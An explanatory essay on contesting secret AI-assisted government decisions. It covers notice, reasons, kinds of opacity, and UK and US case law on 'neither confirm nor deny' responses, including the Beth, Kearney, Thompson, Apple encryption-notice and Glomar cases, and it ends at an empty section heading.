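# How people can contest AI decisions that are kept secret

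## What a challenge needs and what secrecy takes away

Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision before someone who can change it. The term is part of a wider debate about automated decisions. Governments and companies use software to decide, or help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a visa, a disability payment or a job interview, and whom the police or tax inspectors should look at more closely. Some of this software applies a fixed formula. Some uses machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in many past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. Much of it is decision-support software, which gives a human official a score, a flag or a recommendation to weigh before deciding.

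The concern predates AI. In the 1960s American banks began using mainframe computers to share records and calculate the risk that a borrower would default. Congress responded in the early 1970s with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gave people access to their own credit files. Around the same time, the US Supreme Court held in several cases that the state must give people notice and a chance to be heard when it takes away something they are entitled to, such as welfare payments. English judges developed comparable duties of fairness case by case. These protections depend on people being able to find out what happened to them. Secrecy prevents that, sometimes for good reason. For example, a suspect who learns of an investigation can destroy evidence, and a fraudster who knows how a fraud model works can evade it.

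### Five things a challenger needs

In January 2024, researchers Susan Landau, James Dempsey, Ece Kamar and Steven Bellovin held a two-day workshop near Washington on how people could contest government decisions that rely on AI. Officials, academics, benefits lawyers and people who depend on public programmes attended, but several of the main AI developers did not, despite repeated invitations. The workshop report, *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), defines contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". The word "effectively" rules out an appeal that exists on paper but that nobody can use. The organisers' shorter account in Lawfare, also titled *Challenging the Machine*, adds a right to know why the government is making the decision and a chance to respond in a way that suits the person's capacities and circumstances.

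In practice a challenger needs five things:

1. to know that someone made a decision about them;
2. to know that an AI system played a part in it;
3. to have the reasons;
4. to be able to answer the evidence;
5. to reach a forum that can change the result.

The forum that hears a challenge may be a court, a tribunal or a more senior official. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 European experts on the regulation and design of AI for *Two Means to an End Goal*, which distinguishes judicial from non-judicial channels and individual from collective challenges. A group can sometimes contest a decision that no single member could, such as the decision to use a system at all.

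Landau and colleagues treat notice as the precondition for everything else. They want agencies to notify the public before adopting a system, and to notify each person whose case the system helped to decide. They extend this to decision-support software. For example, if a lender's rule allows loans only above a credit score of 580 and a program gives an applicant exactly 580, the score has settled the refusal even though a loan officer signs it.

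A person can know the reasons for a decision without being able to answer the evidence behind it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whose lender cites "insufficient credit history" and a high debt-to-income ratio. The applicant understands the refusal, but she cannot check whether the lender had the right data about her, test whether a different figure would have changed the decision, or compare herself with people the lender accepted.

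How much evidence a challenger needs depends on what went wrong. Landau and colleagues list several kinds of error: the program may have learned from biased or irrelevant data, its rules may misstate the law, it may hold false facts about the person, an official may misread its output, and a statistical tool will get some cases wrong even when everyone uses it properly. People can usually correct only the false facts from their own knowledge, and then only if they learn what those facts were. Showing any of the other errors requires access to the system or to its results for other people. It also requires good records, because a challenger has nothing to examine if the agency cannot re-run the version of the software it used for the decision.

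Stewart tried to measure how much access matters by coding 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. Among the finished cases, challengers who obtained at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly explains much of the gap, since people with strong cases are more likely to get disclosure and to persist. The coding also widens the gap. Stewart, who coded every dispute alone, recorded borderline cases as partial access when challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that already have stronger cases. The figures are better evidence of where challenges stall than of how many more would succeed if courts ordered disclosure.

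Access does not guarantee a win either. Six cases against online platforms failed after full scrutiny of the algorithm because Section 230, a US statute, shields platforms from liability. What a forum may decide therefore matters as much as whether it exists. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) compares existing schemes on two scales: from precise rules to open-ended standards, and from procedure alone to procedure plus substantive rights. A purely procedural scheme guarantees that someone will look at the complaint again but leaves open what would count as winning.

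Benefits lawyers at the 2024 workshop described what this looks like in American hearings over home care. The legal test is medical necessity, but some judges ask only whether the nurse filled in the assessment form correctly. They treat as irrelevant a claimant's explanation that she needs two hours to get out of bed. The lawyers call this "criteria displacement", meaning that the tool's output takes the place of the legal test. The form has 286 questions, of which 60 affect the result, and a claimant who does not know the formula cannot tell which 60. The lawyers put the success rate of such appeals below 5 per cent, though the workshop summary gives no source for the figure. A successful appeal changes the claimant's own award but not the software.

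### Three secrets and one traveller

An organisation can hide that it made a decision (a secret decision), that an AI system was involved or how the system works (a secret system), or the facts and reasoning the organisation relied on (secret grounds).

Nadia flies to London several times a year. The border agency runs every passenger's booking details through a risk model. Eighteen months ago, Nadia bought a phone contract and received a number that once belonged to a man under investigation. The model gives her a high risk score because of the number. An official sees the score and marks her record so that officers will question her every time she arrives.

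If the agency keeps the decision secret, Nadia knows only that officers keep stopping her and calling the stops routine. She can complain that an officer was rude, but she doesn't know that her record has an entry to remove. If she asks, the agency may refuse to say whether an entry exists, even if there is none. This practice is called "neither confirm nor deny".

Now suppose the agency admits the decision but hides the system. It writes to Nadia that an official marked her record after considering her pattern of travel. She sends in her employer's account of her business trips. Her answer is honest and complete, but it doesn't address the model's score, which influenced the official and which the letter didn't mention. She does not know to ask how often the model is wrong or whether officials ever overrule it.

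If the grounds are secret, the letter says that a risk model flagged Nadia and that an official acted on the flag, but it withholds the rest for security reasons. Nadia knows which decision to challenge but not what to argue against it. One sentence from her about the phone contract would probably settle the case, but she has no reason to write it because she doesn't know the contract matters.

| What Nadia needs | Secret decision | Secret system | Secret grounds |
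|---|---|---|---|
| To know of the decision | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| To know that AI played a part | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Reasons | Lost | Incomplete and misleading | Lost, or a bare formula |
| To answer the evidence | Lost | Cannot question the model | Lost |
| A forum | Open, but she has no cause to go | Open, but hears the wrong argument | Open, but may hear the evidence from one side only |

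Secrecy affects whether a case reaches a court or tribunal and what the person bringing it can argue, but it rarely leaves them with nowhere to bring it. Britain even has a court for complaints about covert investigation, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

### Where the opacity comes from

The agency might have any of three reasons for not explaining Nadia's score. Officials may fear that smugglers would learn from disclosure how to avoid being flagged (state secrecy). The company that sold the model may insist that its workings are a trade secret (commercial secrecy). Or the model's makers may be unable to say why it gave her that score.

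The best-known typology, in Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), is slightly different. It distinguishes deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from machine learning itself and the scale at which it runs. For a legal challenge, it helps to split deliberate secrecy in two, because governments and companies protect their secrets under different rules and in front of different judges. Technical illiteracy then mainly adds a cost, since a challenger who obtains the code still has to pay somebody to read it.

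A long dispute in Idaho shows how far deliberate secrecy can go even when the technology is simple. In 2011 the state began using a "budget tool" to set the value of home care for disabled people, and it called the tool's formulas a trade secret. Legal aid lawyers heard from many people whose care budgets had fallen sharply and who did not know why, and they sued in 2012. According to Landau and colleagues, the lawyers had to fight to establish that an automated system was in use and to get the formula, and then again to get the data behind it. They then spent tens of thousands of dollars on experts to find the flaws. In 2016 a federal court held that the system did not meet the requirements of constitutional due process and ordered access to proprietary information about the assessment. The state then built a new system, and in 2023 it tried to withhold the user's manual from the same claimants.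 A judge rejected that attempt in March 2024.

Idaho could have explained its formula from the start. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow" opacity: the institution knows the reasons, or could find them out, but the person affected does not. Müller's "standard" opacity covers systems that even experts cannot explain. These include many machine-learning models, because their makers choose the data and the training method without knowing which patterns the model will come to rely on. A court order can end shallow opacity, but it cannot make engineers give an explanation they do not have. Tools that estimate afterwards which inputs mattered can misdescribe the model.

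Müller uses "deep" opacity to mean that nobody can know in advance what a body of data might reveal, because a new method or a second dataset may bring out facts that no present analysis shows. An honest border agency could tell Nadia everything about her score and still have no basis for promising that her booking records contain nothing sensitive about her. Müller concludes that, for privacy law, this means people cannot give informed consent to uses that even experts cannot foresee. Standard opacity is the more immediate obstacle for someone contesting a decision already made.

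State secrecy and unexplainable models can also occur together. Ashley Deeks, an American scholar of national security law, calls this a "double black box" in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. The outer box is classified defence and intelligence decisions, which legislators struggle to oversee and courts mostly leave to the government. The inner box is the AI tools that officials now use in this work, such as software that searches thousands of hours of drone footage for threats. The officials themselves cannot fully explain the tools' outputs. Deeks argues that each box makes the other worse. Overseers who already find it hard to learn whether an operation was lawful must also work out whether a particular tool complies with the law, and when something goes wrong they must divide the blame between the officials and an algorithm.

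Deeks's remedies rely on people and organisations that can examine secret programmes on the public's behalf: congressional committees, judges, government lawyers, inspectors general, whistleblowers and less obvious candidates such as foreign allies and technology companies. The list is sensible for catching unlawful programmes, but it leaves out the person a decision harms.

### Two reasons for wanting contestability

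Whether that omission matters depends on what contestability is for. One answer is that it corrects errors. Nadia knows about her phone contract and the agency does not, so hearing from her leads to a better decision, and her complaint may also expose a fault that affects other travellers. On this view, the value of a right to challenge depends on the harm it prevents. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025), a study of AI tools that assist judges, traces the purest form of this argument to the economic analysis of law, which weighs the cost of wrong decisions against the cost of the procedures that prevent them. A cheap system that makes a few mistakes in minor cases can pass that test even if nobody can contest its output.

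The other answer is that people should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them, whether or not it changes the result. An eighteenth-century English judge remarked that God let Adam make his defence before passing sentence. An all-knowing judge had nothing to learn from the hearing, so it must have served some other purpose. Kaminski and Urban defend an individual right to contest AI decisions partly on this ground. They note that American proposals for regulating AI concentrate on checking whole systems in advance, and they want to add a personal right modelled on constitutional due process. Psychological research gives them some support. People care about the fairness of a procedure separately from its outcome, and they take poor treatment by officials as a sign that they matter less.

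The two reasons usually favour the same safeguards, but under secrecy they can favour different ones. If an inspector with security clearance reads Nadia's file, notices the date on the phone contract and deletes the entry, the error is corrected. But Nadia has had no part in the correction and may never learn that the error existed, so the inspection serves accuracy without serving her standing as someone with a right to answer. Many of the procedures that work best with secret material have the same limitation.

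An explanation can also show respect without helping to correct errors. Metikoš and van Domselaar consider an explanation that is plausible but does not match how the model really works. It is close to useless for correcting errors, because the challenger attacks factors that played little part in the decision. Someone who cares mainly about respect may accept it, on the argument that human judges do not disclose their real motives either and that litigants argue with the reasons judges give. Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that a ritual of explanation can lend legitimacy to a system that goes on making the same mistakes. Nadia could spend an hour debating her travel pattern with a courteous official, leave feeling that he had listened, and still find officers waiting for her at the gate next time.

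## Neither confirm nor deny in court

If Nadia asks the border agency whether it has marked her record, it may reply that it can neither confirm nor deny this, which British lawyers shorten to NCND. A traveller with an unmarked record would get the same reply, and the practice works only if the agency is consistent about this.

### Why the answer has to be the same

Suppose 1,000 travellers ask whether the agency has marked them, and it has marked ten. If it told the other 990 that they weren't marked, the ten who got no such reassurance would know that they were. Keenan and Basri (2026), two legal scholars at University College London, argue in *The Ticker Tape* that a government that denied false claims but stayed silent on true ones would reveal which were true. So the agency sends all 1,000 people the same letter, which leaves each traveller's chance of having been marked at one in 100.

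Partial exceptions to "neither confirm nor deny" also reveal information. Suppose an agency has marked ten of 1,000 travellers. It reassures 891 of the 990 unmarked travellers, those whose cases look most harmless, and sends everyone else the standard letter. That letter goes to 99 unmarked people and ten marked ones, so each recipient's chance of being marked rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the agency reassures 980, the chance is one in two. The agency has disclosed nothing from any recipient's own file, but its reassurances to other people have made the letter evidence that its recipient is marked.

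Confirmations reveal information in a different way. If the agency confirms a mark whenever it thinks doing so is harmless, people who get no answer can infer that any mark against them matters. A smuggling ring could have every member ask and look for any answer that differs.

Even occasionally confirming or denying that someone is an informer can get someone killed. In 2003 newspapers named Freddie Scappaticci, a Belfast man, as a British agent inside the IRA. He denied it and went to court when a minister refused to back his denial. He lost. If the minister had cleared him, the next suspect to be met with silence would have looked guilty. *Mr Vincent Kearney and British Broadcasting Corporation v Chief Constable* (2025), an Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruling on a journalist's phone records, cites the Scappaticci case for the danger that departing from the policy in one case invites inferences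 in others, which can put agents at risk.

How much an exception reveals depends on the reason for it. If the agency confirms only what a minister has already announced, its silence in other cases shows only that no minister has announced anything. But if it confirms whatever it privately judges safe, people can learn something about that judgment from its silence. Courts have been most willing to accept exceptions based on a minister's announcement.

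### A practice and not a rule of law

NCND does not by itself bind a court. In *Al Fawwaz* (2015) the High Court described it as a practice the government adopted to protect the secrecy of intelligence work, and left it to the court to decide whether the government's insistence on it in a given case is rational. The judges gave the example of Abu Qatada, a cleric whom Britain was trying to deport, where the government had confirmed three MI5 interviews with him and let their contents into open proceedings.

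A year earlier, in *DIL v Metropolitan Police*, a group of women sued over relationships with men who turned out to be undercover police officers. The court lifted NCND for two officers whom the state had already acknowledged. The government had conceded in *Scappaticci* that the policy had limits. Sir Joseph Pilling, then the senior civil servant at the Northern Ireland Office, said in sworn evidence that it did not automatically defeat every request and that an overriding reason could justify an exception, although inconsistency would weaken the policy.

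Judges therefore make the final decision, but they normally accept the government's assessment of the risk to national security unless it is irrational or has some other legal flaw. The usual reasons for this restraint are that ministers have access to expertise that judges lack and that they answer to voters if they get it wrong.

The case of a woman known as Beth exposed a weakness in the restraint. Beth says that a former partner, X, seriously abused her, that he was an MI5 informer, and that MI5 breached her human rights by failing to protect her. In June 2024 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (IPT) allowed MI5 to neither confirm nor deny (NCND) that X had worked for it, even to Beth in private. The judges wrote that NCND relies on "the absolute consistency of its application". They thought it largely didn't matter that Beth believed she already knew the answer, and they praised how far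 MI5 had gone to uphold the policy.

MI5 had abandoned the policy four years before. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Beth v Security Service* (2025) records that MI5 authorised its head of communications to tell a BBC journalist, Daniel De Simone, that X was an informer, and that he did so in several conversations in June 2020. A senior officer, "Witness A", later gave evidence that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied it. Witness A had no direct knowledge of the conversations and did not tell the tribunal that he had seen no written records of them. In late 2024, De Simone produced notes and recordings showing that Witness A's evidence was false.

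Official checks had come close to uncovering the truth before then. In February 2023 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which inspects the intelligence services, sent MI5 a draft report that called the disclosure to De Simone "extraordinary and handled as such". MI5 objected, and the final version of March 2024 no longer suggested any departure from NCND. The counsel to the tribunal, a lawyer who assists the IPT and can argue points in an excluded party's interest, saw the correspondence but felt unable to challenge the inspectors' conclusion. Beth's lawyers, who had the strongest motive to pursue the matter, could not see the correspondence.

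MI5 dropped its "neither confirm nor deny" position in May 2025, and that July the Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepted that its 2024 order had to be set aside. The judges wrote that what had happened "must never happen again". The 2024 panel had properly applied the usual test of whether MI5's assessment was rational, and it was rational on the facts MI5 supplied. A review of the reasoning cannot detect a false premise when only one side can see the evidence.

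### Three rulings in twelve months

In the year or so after Beth's case collapsed, British judges decided three disputes over official silence. The state won two of them.

| | Kearney and BBC | Thompson inquest | Apple and Privacy International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
| Court | IPT | Supreme Court | IPT |
| The secret | Any further MI5 access to journalists' phone records | Whether the security forces had secret information about a killing | Whether the Home Secretary had given Apple an order |
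| What the judges asked | Is MI5's reliance on NCND irrational or legally flawed? | Where does the overall public interest lie? | Has the Home Secretary shown that confirmation would do damage? |
| Result | MI5 may stay silent | The coroner may not release either summary | The order's existence is public, its contents are not |

The journalist Vincent Kearney and the BBC complained to the IPT. In September 2025 MI5 admitted that it had obtained his communications data, which shows whom a person contacted and when, in 2006 and 2009 while trying to identify his sources. MI5 had followed the official code of the time, but the code did not include the stricter justification that human rights law requires before the state tries to identify journalists' sources. MI5 accepted that it had breached his rights by obtaining the data, and again by sharing some of it with the police in Northern Ireland.

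In late October MI5 released summaries of the applications. The summaries left out the number of applications, the period they covered and the data MI5 obtained. MI5 would not say whether it had made other requests that it considered lawful, or whether it had looked at the records of other BBC staff.

Kearney and the BBC argued that this was incoherent because the usual defence of NCND is consistency, and MI5 had already been inconsistent by describing its methods in some detail. They also needed the missing facts to explain what harm the surveillance had done, and they objected to leaving the details of a finding of illegality to the body that had acted illegally.

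The tribunal sided with MI5 and gave some of its reasons only in a CLOSED judgment, which the complainants may not read. Its open reasoning departed sharply from the 2024 ruling in Beth. The judges now held that no absolute principle requires the state to apply NCND uniformly. They reasoned that agencies would admit less if every admission ended their right to stay silent about everything else. The judges acknowledged that Kearney would have to argue about a remedy without knowing the full facts and called this an inevitable result of the tribunal's rules. They decided the remedy separately in July 2026.

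The argument about incentives is reasonable, since Kearney did learn something that MI5 could have fought to conceal. But it lets only MI5 decide when to be flexible. Claimants could not get an exception under the 2024 approach because NCND had to be consistent, and under the 2025 approach they cannot use one exception to obtain another because NCND need not be consistent.

The Thompson case came from an inquest into the death of Liam Paul Thompson, who was shot dead in 1994 near a gap in one of the walls dividing nationalist and unionist Belfast. No one has been held accountable for the killing. The coroner, Louisa Fee, had to consider whether the security forces had received information about it from an informer or another secret source. The Northern Ireland Secretary claimed public interest immunity, the rule that keeps evidence out of a case altogether when disclosure would harm the public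 interest more than it helps. His argument rested largely on NCND. Fee accepted the claim for seven folders of documents but decided to release a gist of the last one, which is a summary that leaves out the secret details. She rewrote the gist after discussion with the police, and the Chief Constable accepted the new version, but the Northern Ireland Secretary did not.

The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State* (2025) blocked both versions. The judges found six errors in the coroner's approach:

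1. She applied the wrong test before departing from the minister's assessment of the damage to national security.
2. She thought she had no need to weigh the competing public interests.
3. When she did weigh them, as an alternative, she left the minister's assessment out.
4. She did not obtain the minister's views before deciding to release a summary.
5. She treated the Chief Constable as the person claiming immunity, when it was the minister.
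6. She ignored the fact that the inquest could not finish before 1 May 2024, when a new statute would prevent her from making any findings.

The lower courts had upheld her decision because it fell within a reasonable range. The Supreme Court held that they should have decided for themselves whether she was right. Under its approach, a judge starts from the minister's assessment of how much damage disclosure would do, unless that assessment is irrational or otherwise unlawful. The judge then decides whether the damage outweighs the case for openness, and a higher court can decide that question again.

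The ruling is narrower than the count of six errors suggests. The deadline already meant the inquest would fail, so there was little to weigh in favour of disclosure, and the judges called this particularly relevant. They suggested that a public inquiry with closed hearings could examine the secret material instead. A court might weigh disclosure differently in a case that could still reach a result.

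### How the Apple judges reached the opposite result

A technical capability notice orders a company to maintain its ability to help with surveillance warrants. That help can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served a notice on Apple over Advanced Data Protection, an iCloud setting that keeps the encryption keys only on the user's devices. Apple then withdrew the setting in Britain and challenged the notice in the IPT. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, a company needs the Home Secretary's permission to reveal that it has received a notice.

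The government at first wanted the whole case kept secret, with the hearing left off the public list. In April 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal refused to hide Apple's name or the subject of the claim, though according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, only Apple and the Home Office received the full reasons. Privacy International and three other claimants then brought their own challenge and asked to see the terms of any revised notice, but the tribunal refused. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported that statements by President Trump and other American officials implied a new notice existed, but that neither Apple nor the Home Office had publicly confirmed or denied it.

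Apple's first claim ended after a "change of circumstances", and the company brought a second in July 2026. At a hearing that September, the judges had to decide whether the Home Secretary could keep refusing to confirm the notice. They heard argument first in public, then with Apple but without the campaigners, and finally without either, with counsel to the tribunal arguing on behalf of both. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) published the substance of its decision and put the material it could not release in two further judgments.

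Open justice applies in the IPT, but rule 7 of the tribunal's rules forbids it to disclose anything that would prejudice national security. An earlier ruling had called this an absolute prohibition, so the judges could not weigh damage against openness the way the Supreme Court did in the Thompson case. Apple would lose if confirmation would damage national security, so the case depended on that question.

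It also depended on whose assessment of the damage counted. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), an Administrative Court Blog case note on the ruling, points to a tension between the tribunal's decisions. In one 2025 case, the tribunal assessed the damage itself, giving considerable weight to the government's view. In the April 2025 Apple ruling, it considered itself bound by the Home Secretary's conclusion unless that was irrational or legally flawed. Rule 7 places the duty on the tribunal but does not specify whose assessment should prevail.

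The November judges kept the deferential test but added a condition from the High Court's July 2025 judgment on MI5's false evidence about X. The government earns deference only as far as the court can have "confidence without reservation" in how officials prepared the assessment. The July judgment is also the source of a duty of candour, which Keenan and Basri describe too. Whoever invokes NCND must tell the judges about anything that might count as breaking it, and whether anyone authorised the breach. One of the three judges, Mr Justice Chamberlain, had first-hand reason for caution because he had relied on Witness A's statement when he granted an injunction against the BBC in 2022.

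The Home Secretary's evidence did not meet that standard. Her witness said that ministers and officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied any notice, and that an investigation into the press reports had identified no government source, but gave no details of the investigation. The government also produced no assessment of whether the tribunal's April 2025 disclosures had done harm, although 17 months had passed in which any harm could have become apparent.

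Newspaper reports were evidence against this position. The Times had attributed its confirmation to Home Office sources. The Financial Times had quoted "two senior British officials" in July 2025 and two senior government figures that October. The judges inferred that these briefings took place and that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised them, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. This inference was the most important step in the case, because a government that authorises a briefing abandons its policy, which an unauthorised leak would only breach. A government that briefs newspapers anonymously while telling judges that it never comments is using NCND to control who gets the information.

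The IPT also treated Britain's permission for Apple to brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff as a clear departure from NCND. Two members of the US Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, had written to the tribunal that Britain let Apple brief these officials but not Congress. Their letter, which Senator Wyden's office (2026) published, called it wholly inappropriate for a foreign government to dictate how power is shared in Washington.

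The judges concluded that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the notice, and that a person could find out by asking Google's chatbot. They reasoned that official confirmation would tell hostile states and criminals nothing useful, so the Home Secretary had failed to show that it would do damage. The tribunal then confirmed that the notice existed. According to Keenan and Basri, this was the first time a British court or tribunal had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance-related order against the government's wishes.

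The judges agreed that publishing the notice's contents and all the evidence would harm national security. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains that they postponed deciding which details could come out until the parties had exchanged evidence. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, but two of Apple's five grounds can now go to a fully public hearing, which the parties expect in the first half of 2027. One concerns whether the power extends to interception outside the UK, and the other whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers.

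Lady Carmichael presided over both Kearney and Apple, and the basic test was the same. The state had departed from NCND in each case. In Kearney, MI5 had done so openly, in a letter to the claimants, after consulting counsel to the tribunal about what it could safely disclose, and it could point to further facts that no one outside knew. In Apple, the Home Secretary was defending a secret that officials had already revealed, and the Home Secretary's evidence did not mention that they had revealed it.

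The outcome depends as much on the forum as on the facts. In February 2026, nine months before the Apple ruling, the Information Commissioner's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) addressed a freedom-of-information request about the same notice. The decision upheld the Home Office's refusal to confirm or deny that it held any information. It relied on an exemption for information about the security bodies, which applies without proof of harm or any weighing of the public interest. The public therefore had no right to hear about the notice from the Home Office, which had issued it, even though two national newspapers had reported on it.

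### The American version

In the US, the same reply is called a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. In 1975 Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, asked the CIA for records of its efforts to stop the press reporting on the ship, and it refused to say whether it had such records. In 1976 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that an agency could answer this way, but required it to justify the answer publicly in as much detail as possible. Judges now ask whether the justification is logical or plausible, which is about as deferential as the British test.

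American courts treat earlier disclosures differently. An agency that has officially acknowledged the information loses the right to give a Glomar response, even if it argues that disclosure would cause harm. The Washington court set the conditions for official acknowledgment in *Fitzgibbon v CIA* (1990). The requested information must be as specific as what the government has already released and must match it, and the earlier release must have been official and documented.

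These conditions are strict. A statement by one agency does not generally bind another. In *Frugone v CIA* (1999), a man who said he had worked for the CIA could not rely on letters from the federal personnel office that appeared to confirm it. In 2020 the appeals court in New York held that a tweet by President Trump about ending payments to Syrian rebels had not acknowledged a covert programme. Requesters sometimes win. In *ACLU v CIA* (2013), the Washington court found that, given public remarks by President Obama and senior officials about drone strikes, it was neither logical nor plausible for the CIA to maintain that disclosing whether it had any interest in the subject would reveal something new.

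Apple and the campaigners would probably have struggled under *Fitzgibbon*. The newspapers' sources were anonymous, so the briefings were not documented disclosures, and the public statements came from a foreign government. The IPT avoided both problems by inferring authorisation from the pattern of reporting and then asking whether confirmation would tell an adversary anything new. The IPT's approach gives challengers more ways to win, but less certainty. An American requester who matches an official statement to her request can hold the agency to it, while a British claimant must still persuade the judges that confirmation would do no harm. In both countries, a successful challenger wins only an admission, and the agency can still withhold the contents on other grounds.

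### Consistency and concealment

The government's case for NCND is strongest for informers. MI5 told the IPT in Beth's case that it promises each informer never to reveal their status to third parties, and that it keeps this promise by always giving the same answer. People weigh that promise before they agree to risk their lives, and they cannot know whether a judge twenty years later will find the reasons for an exception compelling. Because the harm from an exception falls on people other than the claimant, the judge in any single case will tend to underestimate it.

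The argument is weaker when the secret is less about named individuals. In Kearney's case Durham police, who were on the government's side, suggested that access to phone records might involve less urgent interests than the identity of informers, and that the state could safely admit to access from many years ago while staying silent about other periods. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), argues that a notice that can remove an encryption service from millions of people is nothing like a live operation. Martin also describes a 2018 essay in which technical officials at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, made a similar case. They argued that details of any scheme for access to encrypted data would probably become public anyway, and that criminals would not simply switch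 services as a result.

Critics also say that NCND hides wrongdoing, and they can point to several cases. The women in *DIL* were suing over the conduct of the officers whose identities the police would neither confirm nor deny. In Beth's case, the High Court found that MI5 had stayed silent long after it had filed evidence showing that Witness A was wrong. This cast formal doubt on De Simone, who was telling the truth. The court did not find that MI5 had adopted NCND to cover anything up, but it ordered a further investigation because it could not rely on MI5's own.

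Even an honest agency benefits from the arrangement, though, because silence about an operation also hides any mistakes in it. The people who decide whether to stay silent work for the organisation that made those mistakes. Greater candour towards judges reduces the problem but does not remove it, because judges depend on the agency to tell them when there is something to disclose. It took a journalist's recordings to expose Witness A, and newspaper reports to undermine the Home Secretary.

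The government can also withdraw or settle a case rather than depart from NCND, as the IPT has noted. Keenan and Basri regard the November ruling as significant because, for the first time, the tribunal took the choice to confirm away from the government. But the government can still withdraw or settle any case that has not reached judgment, and a claimant who accepts a settlement may never learn what happened.

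### Asking whether an AI system flagged you

Under these tests, questions about a system are more likely to succeed than questions about a person. Suppose Nadia asks a court to make the border agency confirm that it scores passengers with a risk model. If ministers have praised the software, or officials have briefed reporters about it, she can follow Apple's example. She can show the judges what is already public, ask who authorised its disclosure, and make the agency explain how official confirmation would help a smuggler. Details of how the model works, such as which booking details raise the score, would probably stay secret.

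Her question about her own record is much harder. No newspaper has reported on her and no official has had reason to mention her, so the arithmetic of the 1,000 letters applies to her exactly. A risk model also creates a danger that a hand-compiled list of suspects does not. A ring could send twenty couriers with different booking habits, have each ask whether they are flagged, and work out from the replies which habits trigger a flag. Honest answers would expose the rule as well as the names. A judge would easily find the agency's refusal rational.

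Suppose an officer at the gate tells her that the computer picked her out. This is some evidence, but it differs from Apple's because nobody authorised the remark. The agency would still arguably have to tell the court about it, and her lawyers could insist that the agency's witness address the remark specifically. A general statement that the agency always neither confirms nor denies should no longer be enough.

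An admission from the agency would help her most, but Kearney's experience suggests it would have limits. She might learn that one flag was unlawful but learn nothing about any others, including those the agency believes were lawful. Her remedy would then depend on facts that counsel to the tribunal could see but she could not.

An agency can also be wrong about its own systems. Witness A gave sworn evidence about conversations that he had not taken part in and had seen no written record of. An official who signs a statement about a risk model may have even less direct knowledge if they rely on colleagues who rely on logs. MI5 no longer had the phone data it had obtained on Kearney, because an automated process deletes such data after a set period. If the border agency also deletes its scores after a set period, it may not know whether the model ever flagged Nadia, and she would still get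 the standard letter.

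## Finding out that an AI system was used

Nadia's letter doesn't mention a risk model, but she has other ways to learn that the border agency uses one. The law sometimes requires officials to disclose a system before anyone asks. Campaigners and journalists have uncovered other systems through contract records, freedom-of-information requests, lawsuits and leaks. Most of these routes show that an agency uses a tool, but not whether the tool was used in a particular person's case.

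| Route | What it can reveal | What usually closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the individual | That a system handled this person's case | Exemptions for crime, immigration control and national security |
| Public register | That a system exists, and its purpose | Exemptions for sensitive tools; non-public entries |
| Freedom-of-information request | Contracts, manuals, impact assessments | Exemptions for national security, law enforcement and commercial interests |
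| Contract and spending records | Supplier, price and dates | Vague descriptions; removal of the record |
| Litigation | Documents about the claimant's own case | Public interest immunity; settlement |
| Leak | Whatever the source can copy | Fear of dismissal or prosecution |

### Notices and registers

UK data protection law requires an organisation to tell people what it does with their data. It must also tell them if a computer makes a decision with serious effects and no human is meaningfully involved. This second duty does not cover decision-support software as long as an official really decides. The border agency could therefore publish a notice that it uses travel data for border security without mentioning the model, because an official marked Nadia's record. It may withhold even the notice where telling people would prejudice crime detection or immigration control, or where national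 security requires secrecy. The same exemptions apply if Nadia asks for a copy of her data.

The EU's AI Act imposes a wider duty, under which organisations that use a "high-risk" system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them, even if the software only advises an official. For police work, however, the Act defers to an older directive that lets governments delay or omit the notice.

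Registers inform the public instead of the individual. Britain's main one is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which a public body describes what a tool does, what data it uses and what part staff play. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024, through policy rather than statute. Police forces may publish records but do not have to. Departments can leave out whatever they could refuse to release under freedom-of-information law. Exempt tools are left off the register without a blank entry, so readers cannot tell from it that they exist.

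The AI Act also creates an EU database of high-risk systems, and anyone will be able to search most of it. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a separate section that only the European Commission and certain national regulators can see. Entries in that section omit the description of data and operating logic that public entries must include. A traveller could therefore learn more about software that screens job applicants than about the software that screened her at the airport. Registration depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

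North American registers have a similar gap. Canadian federal departments must publish an impact assessment for software that helps them make administrative decisions, and American agencies must list their uses of AI every year, but neither rule covers national security systems.

### How a freedom-of-information request works

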